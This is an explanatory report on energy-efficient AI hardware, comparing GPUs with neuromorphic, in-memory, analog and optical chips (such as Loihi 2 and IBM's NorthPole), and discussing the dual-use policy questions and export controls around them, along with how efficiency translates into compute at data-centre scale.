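# Energy-efficient AI hardware: dual-use risks, controls and access

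## What efficient AI hardware is and why it counts as dual-use

Energy-efficient AI hardware means computer chips that do more AI work per unit of energy. The term covers both the graphics processors that fill today's data centres and experimental chips whose designers borrow ideas from the brain. Energy has always been a large part of the cost of computing, because operators pay for electricity to run their machines and then pay again to remove the heat. For AI, these costs have become very large. *AI energy use*, a page of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A more efficient chip lowers the cost for everyone who can get it, including hospitals and weather services but also armies, secret police and criminals, so the subject belongs to security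 policy as much as to engineering.

### Training, inference and the price of an operation

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function:

y_j = f( Σ_i w_ij · x_i )

Here x_i are the inputs, w_ij are the weights, and y_j becomes an input to the next layer. Nearly all the computation is multiplication and addition.

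Training sets the network's weights. The developer feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, sends the error backwards through the layers and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats with the next example. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the present AI boom in 2012, took six days to train on two gaming graphics cards, Carver Mead recalls in *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022), a history of the field he founded. Inference means running the trained network forward once, with the weights fixed. Mead describes it as vastly simpler than training, but many more people do it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. If each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, the model needs about 350 billion operations for every token (a word or piece of a word).

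"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in operations. The usual unit for training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a movable decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second.

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Energy efficiency is useful work per joule, measured in operations per joule for a chip or tokens per joule for a language model. Operations per second per watt is the same measure as operations per joule, because the seconds cancel. A chip can be very fast without being especially efficient, and vice versa. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists figures for the H100, a data-centre processor that NVIDIA announced in 2022, and for Loihi 2, a brain-inspired research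 chip from Intel. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those figures.

| | NVIDIA H100 | Intel Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 3,958 | 33.9 |
| Power, watts | 700 | 2.26 |
| Trillion operations per joule | 5.65 | 15 |
| Time for a job of 3,958 trillion operations | 1 second | 117 seconds |
| Energy for that job | 700 joules | 264 joules |

The H100 is 117 times faster than Loihi 2, but Loihi 2 uses less than 40% as much energy for the same task. In theory, 117 Loihi 2 chips running in parallel would match the H100's speed while drawing 264 watts.

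The comparison holds only on paper, because these are peak ratings and the two chips' ratings count different kinds of operation. NVIDIA's datasheet gives the 3,958 figure "with sparsity", which assumes a network with many zeros that the chip can skip. Without that assumption the speed halves, and so does the efficiency, to about 2.8 trillion operations per joule. For 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is more precise but uses more energy, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the same chip at 1.4 trillion. A single processor therefore has at least three valid efficiency figures, the highest four times the lowest, so anyone who quotes one should also give the number format.

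Memory also limits Loihi 2's advantage to small networks. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (Vogginger, Rostami et al., 2024) describes the chip as having 128 cores with 192 kilobytes of memory each, or about 25 megabytes in all. The H100 has 80 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, storing GPT-3 would take three H100s or roughly 7,000 Loihi 2 chips.

### Brain-inspired chips and their neighbours

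Conventional computers move data between separate memory and processor units, a design called the von Neumann architecture. Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, hardware imitates features of the brain, such as keeping memory beside computation or computing only when a signal arrives. Many of these chips run spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses, roughly as nerve cells do.

The idea of neuromorphic hardware dates from the 1980s and from Mead, then at the California Institute of Technology, who coined the word "neuromorphic" late in that decade. His argument was about energy from the start. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead observed that a typical microprocessor did about 10 million operations a second on one watt, or one operation per ten-millionth of a joule. He estimated that the brain was a billion times more efficient. The estimate is rough because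 it counts every nerve pulse that arrives at a synapse (a junction between nerve cells) as one operation, and nobody knows whether such an event is worth more or less than a digital multiplication. Mead also explained the inefficiency of digital chips without relying on the comparison with the brain. A digital operation in 1990 used about a million times as much energy as switching a single transistor. He attributed a factor of 100 to wiring, because most of the energy went into charging the wires between transistors, and a factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that had to switch for each operation.

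His remedy was to use the physics of the circuit to do arithmetic. Currents that meet on a wire add together, for example, so addition can use almost no energy. Misha Mahowald used this in a silicon retina, a chip that imitates the first stage of vision. Each light sensor sits on a grid of resistors that connects it to six neighbours. The grid settles at a local average of the brightness, and the chip outputs the difference between each point and that average. This makes edges stand out and keeps the sensor working in both bright and dim light. *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants*, a 2025 review, mentions artificial cochleas from the same period and describes how the word "neuromorphic" spread to digital and mixed designs.

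The term "neuromorphic" is now used so widely that specialists disagree about what it covers. Chakrabartty, Thakur and Andreou (2026), in *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?*, write that the field has no statement of principle comparable to those of classical or quantum computing. They list four features that many researchers treat as defining: sparse events in place of a global clock, massive parallelism with memory next to processing, analog computation, and the use of noise as a resource. Most existing platforms, including the largest, lack analog computation and instead use digital circuits to imitate neurons. Chakrabartty and colleagues doubt that such imitation will ever decisively beat graphics processors. Vogginger and colleagues use a narrower definition that counts only hardware that works with spikes or events, while Katti and colleagues include chips that compute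 inside their memory. A regulator's rule about "neuromorphic chips" would therefore cover different products under each definition.

Related kinds of hardware are easier to define. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made for video games. They do many simple calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks, and they are still the standard hardware for training. Specialised digital accelerators are less flexible than GPUs. Google started designing one, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in 2013, after its engineers calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would require it to double its data centres. The TPU's multiplying units sit next to one another, so data moves only a short distance at each step. Google claimed that it performed 30 to 80 times more operations per joule than processors of the time. Mead admires the design as an example of putting memory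 among the processing, which suggests that the boundary between digital accelerators and brain-inspired hardware is no longer clear.

Analog chips continue Mead's original programme. They store each weight as a physical quantity, such as an electrical resistance, so that applying a voltage performs the multiplication and a shared wire adds the results. IBM's research chip HERMES does this with a material that switches between a crystalline and a disordered state. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) explains that optical chips communicate and compute with light instead of electrical signals.

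Brain-inspired (neuromorphic) chips currently supplement GPUs rather than replace them. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, reports that in many projects developers train on conventional accelerators and move only the finished network to the neuromorphic chip. In 2024 Vogginger and colleagues found no neuromorphic hardware in commercial AI data centres. In 2026 Katti and colleagues still thought its large-scale use alongside GPUs was unlikely in the near term, though they expected it sooner in sensors and small robots. Efficient AI hardware therefore includes conventional chips. Most of the efficiency gain so far has come from ordinary GPUs and TPUs, and according to Epoch AI the best of these have doubled their efficiency every two years.

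### Who makes, rents out and regulates the chips

Companies such as NVIDIA, Google and Intel design chips, and universities including Manchester, Heidelberg and Dresden design neuromorphic ones. Foundries, the best known of which is Taiwan's TSMC, manufacture chips to other companies' designs. Cloud providers buy processors in bulk, house them in data centres and rent them out over the internet, so customers can use a great deal of computing power without owning the hardware. Research infrastructures are machines that scientists share, such as Manchester's SpiNNaker, which simulates networks of spiking neurons and has just over a million processor cores. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls and decides which of these products need a licence to leave the country. Its control list has an entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090,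 which classifies them mainly by computing performance.

### Dual-use in law and in the wider sense

"Dual-use" has a fairly narrow legal meaning. In *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, BIS applies the term to items that have civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, military affairs or weapons of mass destruction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, also cover purely civilian goods and some exclusively military ones, so an American official does not have to prove that a chip is dual-use before restricting it.

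In the wider sense, a technology is dual-use if people can do both good and harm with it, whether or not an army is involved. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) takes a view close to this. It covers hostile states and terrorists, but also careless companies, researchers and private citizens who might cause a disaster by accident, and it discusses repressive governments that use computer vision to watch their own people. It explains that the problem is harder than it was in the Cold War because private firms now drive innovation, often without the state's help and sometimes against its wishes, and because the worry extends beyond nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to ordinary warfare. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly notes that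 the original controls dealt with items that had clear military uses, while today's sensitive products more often start out in the commercial sector.

The H100 fits both senses. NVIDIA advertises it for civil uses such as chatbots, business analytics, DNA sequence alignment and protein structure prediction. The chip can do all of these because it multiplies matrices, which can hold medical or military data. According to CNAS, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022 because they underpin Chinese defence and surveillance technologies. The defence use meets the legal definition of dual-use, and surveillance falls under the wider one. More specialised chips are not much easier to classify. Katti and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which Intel's Loihi chip steered an insect-sized drone by sight, an ability drones need both to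 inspect bridges and to follow people.

A laptop is also dual-use by this standard, so a government cannot decide what to do from the label alone. A chip that does the same work on a third of the energy might only lower the energy bill for people who could already afford the work, or it might give a battery-powered device or a group a capability it could not have had before. The case for restrictions is much stronger if efficiency often provides new capabilities in this way.

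Another question is whether to control hardware rather than models or their uses. Gallagher and colleagues think it may be feasible to control physical goods that have few suppliers, but they expect attempts to deny access to software to fail. They think the most powerful interested parties would consider AI as a whole neither feasible nor desirable to control, which helps explain why governments have turned to chips. Some laws impose a duty or restriction above a certain amount of compute, called a compute threshold. These thresholds are based on the number of operations, regardless of how little energy they used.

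Any restriction also raises the question of who should have access, and on what grounds. Sellers and cloud providers can carry out know-your-customer checks, which identify a customer and its owners. But developers may release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone running such a model at home doesn't have to pass a cloud provider's checks or pay for training, and needs only a machine that is good enough at inference.

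## How brain-inspired and other low-power chips save energy

A chip running a neural network usually uses much more energy to move numbers to its arithmetic circuits than to do the arithmetic. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy for a 64-bit read from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor chip, at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules. Most low-power designs save energy by avoiding memory transfers, and the rest reduce the energy used for arithmetic.

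### Where a conventional chip uses its energy

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it can use each weight it fetches for every token of the prompt. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and fetches the weights again for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters (essentially its weights) takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. For a single user, the chip therefore moves 16 gigabytes to produce one token and performs only about one operation per byte.

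An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. It must do almost 300 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, and with one user those circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

By Patel and Singh's figures, reading those 16 gigabytes takes 2.6 to 5.2 joules, while the arithmetic takes about 0.05. The figures come from an older generation of chips, and the upper one is too high for an H100. Reading 3.35 trillion bytes a second at 2,600 picojoules per 8 bytes would take about 1,090 watts, and NVIDIA rates the entire card at 700. The memory stacked beside a modern GPU must therefore take less energy to read. But even if reading the weights took a tenth of the energy Patel and Singh give, it would still use several times as much as the arithmetic.

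Data centres get around this by batching, which means serving many users at once so that one read of the weights produces a token for each of them. Roughly:

energy per token ≈ arithmetic + (reading the weights) / B + reading the user's cache

Here B is the batch size, the number of users served together. The cache holds intermediate results from the conversation so far. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the energy needed to read it. For Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the cache takes up about half a gigabyte after 4,000 tokens and would reach 17 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, more than the weights.

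The advantage of a chip that avoids fetching weights depends heavily on batch size. It is huge at a batch size of 1, which is typical of a drone or hearing aid with one user. Much of it disappears at a batch size of 64, which a data centre can reach because it serves thousands of users.

### Memory beside computation

The most direct way to avoid fetching weights from external memory is to keep them on the same chip as the arithmetic, in a fast memory called SRAM. IBM's NorthPole, a chip for inference only, has 256 cores with 0.75 megabytes of memory each, or 192 megabytes in all. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) give the combined bandwidth between memory and cores as 13 terabytes a second, almost four times that of an H100's external memory. The data also travels a much shorter distance.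 If a model is too big for one chip, IBM splits it by layers across several, and each chip passes only a short list of numbers to the next.

The drawback of SRAM is that it takes up more space than DRAM, because each bit needs several transistors instead of one transistor and a capacitor. NorthPole is about as large as an H100 and holds 192 megabytes of SRAM, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes of DRAM beside the chip.

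Companies that don't call their chips brain-inspired have made the same trade-off. Groq's processor has 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, so serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 processors and uses 1 to 3 joules per token, according to Patel and Singh. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and fits 44 gigabytes of memory on it. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, reportedly for about $20 billion, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras through 2028. Speed was a large part of the appeal in both deals.

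Chipmakers can also put arithmetic units inside memory chips. Samsung has built chips that place small units of this kind beside the storage banks. The units can read 4.92 terabytes a second, compared with 1.23 through the chip's external connection, but they take up space that could have held more data. A research design called AttAcc uses such memory only for attention, the step that reads the cache, and leaves the rest to a GPU. For a 175-billion-parameter model, its designers reported up to 2.67 times the energy efficiency of a conventional system with equal memory. Patel and Singh consider this kind of hybrid the most promising near-term answer to the memory problem.

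### Low-precision arithmetic

Storing a weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory it needs and the energy to fetch it by a factor of four. It also reduces the energy needed for multiplication, because the size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

The conversion is called quantization. In its simplest form, an engineer takes the range between the largest and smallest numbers in a set, divides it into equal steps and rounds every number to the nearest step. With N bits the step size is:

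Δ = (max − min) / (2^N − 1)

A 4-bit format has only 16 levels, so a few extreme values can ruin the result. In language models above about 6.7 billion parameters, some of the values that pass between layers (the activations) are around a hundred times larger than the rest. If the 16 levels are spread out to include them, nearly all the ordinary values round to the same level. Engineers deal with this by keeping the extreme values at higher precision, by rescaling the weights to compensate, or by training the model further at low precision. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at low precision for two more weeks on eight H100s, which brought its average score on 19 benchmarks back to that of the 16-bit original.

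Conventional chips use low-precision arithmetic as well as brain-inspired ones. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and quantized open-weight models are common. A more extreme version limits each weight to three values, −c, 0 and +c. The chip then only has to add, subtract or skip each input, and can multiply by c once at the end. This suits brain-inspired chips well, since many of them can add numbers using little energy and skip zeros.

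### Event-driven spikes

The standard unit of a spiking network, called a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, keeps a running total U:

U[t] = β · U[t−1] + Σ_i w_i · s_i[t]

Each input s_i is 1 if a pulse arrives at time step t and 0 if none does. The factor β is less than 1, so the total U leaks away when no pulses arrive. When U passes a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and resets. Because the inputs are ones and zeros, the chip adds a weight when a pulse arrives and does nothing otherwise.

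Spiking chips save a lot of energy when their input rarely changes. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Spike-driven Large Language Model* that Speck, a chip that combines an event-based camera sensor with a spiking processor, draws 0.42 milliwatts at rest and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks. At these power levels, a small battery could run it for days.

One pulse carries very little information, so the network has to spread pulses over several time steps to represent a number. If there are T steps and a fraction r of them contain a pulse, the chip does r × T additions in place of one multiplication. With 15 steps and a pulse in every fifth, the chip does three additions and may have to read the weight for each one. Spiking therefore saves energy only if both r and T stay low.

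More time steps also take longer. *Neuromorphic computing for content-based image retrieval* (2022) reports that a spiking network on Intel's first Loihi chip took 3 milliseconds per example with 16 time steps and 12 milliseconds with 128. An NVIDIA V100 running the ordinary version of the network took 1.3 milliseconds per example when processing one at a time, and 0.0075 milliseconds per example in batches of 4,096.

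Recent work on language models aims to reduce both r and T. Xu and colleagues allow negative as well as positive pulses, which halves the number of steps, and set small values to zero so that fewer neurons fire. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, they report up to 13 times less energy use than a 4-bit baseline. They offer the model as a guide for designing future chips. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller saving for a 5-billion-parameter model. About 64% of the positions in the model's pulse sequences are empty, but in a simulated circuit this lowers power by only 46 to 48% compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. The smaller saving is easier to believe because it comes from simulating a circuit, not just counting operations. However, it has not been measured on a physical chip, and the paper's speed measurements come from GPUs.

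### Analog and optical computation

The devices that hold an analog chip's weights form a grid. If G_ij is the conductance of one device (the inverse of its resistance) and V_i is the voltage on its row, the current in column j is:

I_j = Σ_i G_ij · V_i

The grid computes all of its columns at once without moving any weights. In principle it is the most efficient method of all.

In phase-change memory, which IBM's HERMES uses, the conductances drift from their set values over time, and in resistive memory they vary from one device to the next. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence*, a 2026 perspective, puts fully analog versions at level 4 to 5 on the nine-level scale of technological maturity, which means they are prototypes, not products. Digital designs avoid these problems. Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, writes that analog circuits inherently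 use less energy, but that digital ones behave the same way every time and can use the most advanced manufacturing processes. This is why Loihi 2, NorthPole and SpiNNaker are all digital.

Optical chips do the same sum with light. One common design multiplies by sending light through a mesh of interferometers whose settings represent the weights. Noise limits the precision, and the fixed function f that each unit applies is hard to perform optically, so the signal usually has to be converted back to electronic form after each layer. Patel and Singh report that the converters between light and electronics take up most of the energy and chip area. There is also no practical optical memory, so even a perfect optical multiplier would have to get its weights from electronic memory, which is where electronic chips already use most of their energy.

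Investors have put a lot of money into optics, mainly for communication. Lightmatter had raised $850 million by October 2025. It has an optical AI processor, but its recent products mostly use light to connect ordinary chips to one another.

### IBM's NorthPole test

The best-known efficiency result for a brain-inspired chip is from 2024, when Appuswamy and colleagues at IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on a server with 16 NorthPole cards. The system produced 28,356 tokens per second while the cards drew 672 watts, or about 42 tokens per joule. An H100 running the same model produced 0.58 tokens per joule, which gives the widely quoted figure that NorthPole is about 73 times as efficient.

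The paper also contains less flattering comparisons. The last column here is calculated from its results.

| System | Batch size | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1,772 | 0.99 | 42.2 | – |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 73 times |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 8.8 times |
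| NVIDIA L4 | 64 | 1,381 | 46.3 | 19.2 | 2.2 times |

The factor of 73 compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one. IBM chose the single-user figure because it gives the GPU's fastest response, which is fair for someone who needs each token within a millisecond or two. But a cloud provider would not run an H100 for one user at a time. When it serves 16, the ratio falls to 8.8. The L4, a small GPU built for inference, comes within a factor of 2.2 of NorthPole, although each user waits 47 times longer for a token.

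Some other details of the comparison favour NorthPole. All the systems used 4-bit weights, but NorthPole also used 4-bit activations while the GPUs used 16-bit ones, because IBM knew of no GPU software that could do otherwise. IBM measured the power of its own cards but used a single fixed figure for each GPU at every batch size, which it acknowledges may make the GPUs look worse than they are. The H100's single-user speed is also suspiciously low. Three billion 4-bit weights take up 1.5 gigabytes, so generating 406 tokens per second requires reading about 0.6 terabytes per second, roughly a fifth of what the H100's memory can deliver. Overheads probably slowed it, and better software might have removed them.

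The H100 benefits from a 4-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations ahead of NorthPole's 12-nanometre one. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reports that NorthPole handled 25 times as many images per joule as the V100, an older NVIDIA chip of similar size, transistor count and process. Patel and Singh put NorthPole's advantage over an H100 in image recognition at up to five times. The design saves energy, but GPUs have made up much of the difference through better manufacturing and lower precision.

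IBM's NorthPole chip did so well in 2024 because its circuits didn't have to wait for memory, not because its arithmetic used less energy. IBM rates a 288-card NorthPole system at 115 thousand trillion 4-bit operations a second, or about 400 trillion per card. A card draws 42 to 55 watts on language models, which works out to 7 to 10 trillion operations per joule. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, does about 9 to 10 trillion per joule at 4 bits, so the two chips' rated efficiency is nearly equal. Appuswamy and colleagues also credit memory bandwidth first and low precision second.

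### Is NorthPole event-driven?

In the policy paper *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) use the 2024 test as evidence that rules based on counting operations don't capture the efficiency of event-driven chips, because these chips have no simple equivalent of a floating-point operation. They also describe the GPUs in the test as using 16-bit weights, but only the activations were 16-bit.

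Each NorthPole core multiplies a vector by a matrix and does 2,048 operations per clock cycle at 8 bits, 4,096 at 4 bits or 8,192 at 2 bits. The chip is not event-driven and does not use spikes. It can be mistaken for a spiking chip because IBM describes it as inspired by the brain and IBM's earlier TrueNorth chip, from 2014, did use spikes. Anyone can count NorthPole's operations in the same way as a GPU's, which matters for export rules. Loihi 2 supports Kashif and colleagues' argument better.

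### The memory limit

NorthPole's small memory becomes a serious problem for large models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight:

500 gigabytes / 0.192 gigabytes per card ≈ 2,600 cards

This leaves no room for the users' caches. IBM's plans show how much room they need. By the same calculation, a 120-billion-parameter model would fit on 313 cards, but DeBole and colleagues allocate 440. At that ratio, even the smallest installation for a trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700 cards, or 13 racks. Three B200s, with 192 gigabytes each, could hold the same model's weights in a single server. The racks would produce tokens much faster, so this isn't a comparison of energy per token.

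A larger model also makes the cards less efficient. In 2025 DeBole and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 cards. It produced 9,552 tokens per second, counting the time to read the prompts, and the whole system drew 10 kilowatts. That is about one token per joule, compared with 42 in the 2024 test. Part of the drop arises because the 2025 figure includes the servers and the 2024 figure covers only the cards. An idle server of the type IBM used in 2025 draws 615 watts, almost as much as the 16 cards it holds. The 2025 model was also larger and used 8-bit activations.

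But output per card also fell, from 1,772 tokens per second to 114, probably because of memory again. All the caches have to fit on the chips, which limited the system to 28 users. Each user's next token moves from one card to the next, as on an assembly line, so 28 users can't keep 84 cards busy.

### Loihi 2 and large spiking systems

Loihi 2 has produced larger proportional energy savings than NorthPole, but on much smaller tasks. Kashif and colleagues cite a figure of about 0.0025 millijoules for recognising one handwritten digit, against 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU, which is 4,000 to 12,000 times as much.

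The task is MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of the digits 0 to 9, which a tiny network can classify. The one that *Learning and inference with correlated neural variability* describes on a first-generation Loihi has a single hidden layer. A network this small fits on one neuromorphic chip with no outside memory, whereas a GPU given one digit at a time uses most of its energy just staying switched on. Kashif and colleagues don't give the GPU's batch size. In the image-retrieval test, batching cut the V100's time per example by a factor of 170, and a similar gain here would reduce the ratio to between 25 and 70. That would still be impressive for a sensor, but it is almost no evidence about a model with a million times as many weights.

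In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model for Intel's brain-inspired chip. The model has 370 million parameters and uses three-valued weights, so it needs no matrix multiplication. They estimate that Loihi 2 would use 405 millijoules per generated token and produce 41.5 tokens per second. Two conventional models of similar size on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for robots and other devices, used at least 719 millijoules per token and produced about 15 tokens per second. Loihi 2 would therefore save about half the energy, and the saving grows with longer texts because its energy per token stays constant.

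The same three-valued model took about 10 joules per token on an H100, 24 times as much as on Loihi 2, but only because the H100 was serving one user. When reading a long prompt, which lets a GPU process many tokens at once, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token and Loihi 2 used 3.7. The Loihi numbers are preliminary estimates. Some of the energy saving also comes from accepting worse answers. The 370-million-parameter version of the model averaged 39.6% on six language tests, while the Qwen model with 500 million parameters averaged 51.1%.

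Intel and others have also connected many such chips. Hala Point, which Intel installed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion artificial neurons. China's Darwin Monkey has more than 2 billion neurons on 960 chips and draws about 2,000 watts. These neuron counts don't translate into AI capability. With about 25 megabytes per chip, Hala Point has around 28 gigabytes of memory in its cores, roughly a third of what a single H100 has.

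Spiking language models have grown faster than the hardware that could run them as spikes. *SpikingBrain* (2025), Pan and colleagues' earlier project, reached 76 billion parameters. Patel and Singh overlook it when they write that the largest spiking models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than today's deployed models. Its developers trained it on chips from MetaX, a Chinese company, and describe this as the first large-scale training of brain-inspired language models without NVIDIA hardware. But the MetaX chips are conventional accelerators that handle the spikes as ordinary numbers. Patel and Singh are still right on their main point, that no neuromorphic chip can run a model of the size that leading companies deploy.

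### Why data centres still use conventional chips

Conventional chips have kept improving in the meantime. This table uses Patel and Singh's figures for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, with efficiency calculated from speed and power.

| Chip | Power, watts | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per joule | Memory, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 400 | 312 | 0.8 | 80 |
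| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 700 | 990 | 1.4 | 80 |
| AMD MI300X | 750 | 1,307 | 1.7 | 192 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 192 |
| Google TPU v7 (2025) | 600 | 2,307 | 3.8 | 192 |

Google's chip does almost five times as many operations per joule as NVIDIA's 2020 chip and has more than twice the memory. A neuromorphic chip that takes several years to develop has to beat the accelerators on sale when it is finished, and those will already use some of the same ideas.

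Neuromorphic chips haven't entered commercial AI data centres mainly because of memory and batching. They work best with small models and one user at a time, but data centres mostly run large models for many users. Most neuromorphic chips are also of little use for training large models, so an operator would have to buy them in addition to GPUs.

Software is another obstacle. Developers have written programs for CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, for years, and switching is hard even between GPUs. In independent tests, AMD's MI300X reached only about 620 of its advertised 1,307 trillion operations per second, a shortfall Patel and Singh attribute to immature software. A chip that needs a different kind of neural network is harder still to adopt. Adoption may be getting easier, since Pan and colleagues converted Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models into spiking hybrids in under 7,000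 GPU-hours, and the text version kept over 95% of the original's average performance.

Buyers also have trouble comparing the products. Developers of neuromorphic chips have reported results in synaptic operations per second, joules per inference or spikes per neuron, often on tasks they chose themselves. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), written by a large group from universities and companies including Intel, proposed a common benchmark. Kashif and colleagues say it sets standard tasks and requires developers to report accuracy, speed, power and energy per sample for any type of chip. Many of the tasks they list, such as recognising gestures or small images, are things a sensor might do. A cloud provider could not use them to judge how a chip handles a large language model with 64 users.

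The neuromorphic industry is still tiny. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing* cites an estimate from the market research firm Yole Group that neuromorphic sensing and computing was worth $28 million worldwide in 2024, about the price of a thousand H100s. Yole expects $822 million by 2029. The more successful new chip companies, including Groq and Cerebras, sell specialised digital accelerators for the language models that customers already use, as do start-ups such as Etched and d-Matrix. IBM has moved NorthPole towards production, but in late 2025 still described the chip as a research prototype.

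Neuromorphic companies have had more success outside the data centre. BrainChip, which licenses the design of its spiking processor Akida to other chipmakers, targets wearables and other devices that run on milliwatts. NASA has evaluated Akida for spaceflight, and Frontgrade Gaisler has licensed it for use in space-grade chips. BrainChip is also developing a version that would run a language model of about 1.2 billion parameters entirely on the device.

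## How cheaper computation turns into capability at scale

Four quantities determine how much computation a data centre can do:

compute = power × operations per joule × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, after the time they lose waiting for data.

Take 10 megawatts of chips as efficient as the H100, which does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its peak. If they run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is:

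10^7 joules per second × 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10^26 operations, so this run would be a little under half that size.

The example counts only the power that reaches the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre at peak load uses 2.44 watts in total for every watt its GPUs draw, with the rest going to other server components, networking, cooling and electrical losses. A site with a 10-megawatt connection can therefore power only about 4.1 megawatts of chips, and the 90-day run falls to 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

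These overheads also limit how much power an efficient chip can save by itself. If the GPUs drew a tenth of the power and the other equipment in the servers and the network stayed the same, the site would still need almost half as much power as before. That estimate is a little high, because the fans and power supplies would also use less power. But to cut the site's total power use tenfold, engineers would have to redesign the rest of the system too.

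### Faster chips and lower-power chips

If the whole system became ten times as efficient, the developer could do ten times as much computation on 10 megawatts or repeat the original run on 1 megawatt. The number of chips needed depends on whether each chip has become faster or only draws less power. The table again counts only the power that reaches the chips, assuming 700 watts for each original chip.

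| | Chips | Power, megawatts | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-class chips | 14,300 | 10 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Ten times the speed, same power per chip | 14,300 | 10 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Same speed, a tenth of the power per chip | 14,300 | 1 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Same speed, a tenth of the power, full 10 megawatts | 143,000 | 10 | 4.4 × 10^26 |

A developer whose chips keep their old speed has to buy ten times as many to use the full 10 megawatts. At about $28,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, they would cost $4 billion instead of $400 million. That many chips might also be hard to find. When Epoch AI launched its database of large data centres in late 2025, it estimated that all the AI chips delivered worldwide were equivalent to about 15 million H100s, so the project would need about 1% of them. Brain-inspired chips such as Loihi 2 would have this problem, because they draw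 little power but are much slower than an H100.

Using less electricity does little by itself to make computation cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a large American data centre costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, including the cost of capital. Its assumptions about electricity prices and usage imply that energy makes up about 7% of that total, so even free electricity would save no more than that, although more efficient chips would also need less cooling and smaller substations. Most of the money goes on hardware, so computation won't become much cheaper until hardware costs less per operation.

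### What holds back each kind of developer

Efficiency is worth more to a developer that cannot get enough power at any price. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that American developers are now in that position, and that power limits new AI computing more than chips do. It cites ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, as warning that energy use could cap training. The magazine Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck but attributes it to grid connections rather than a shortage of energy. Grid operators have to study how each new plant or data centre will affect the network, and the median wait for a power plant has grown from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

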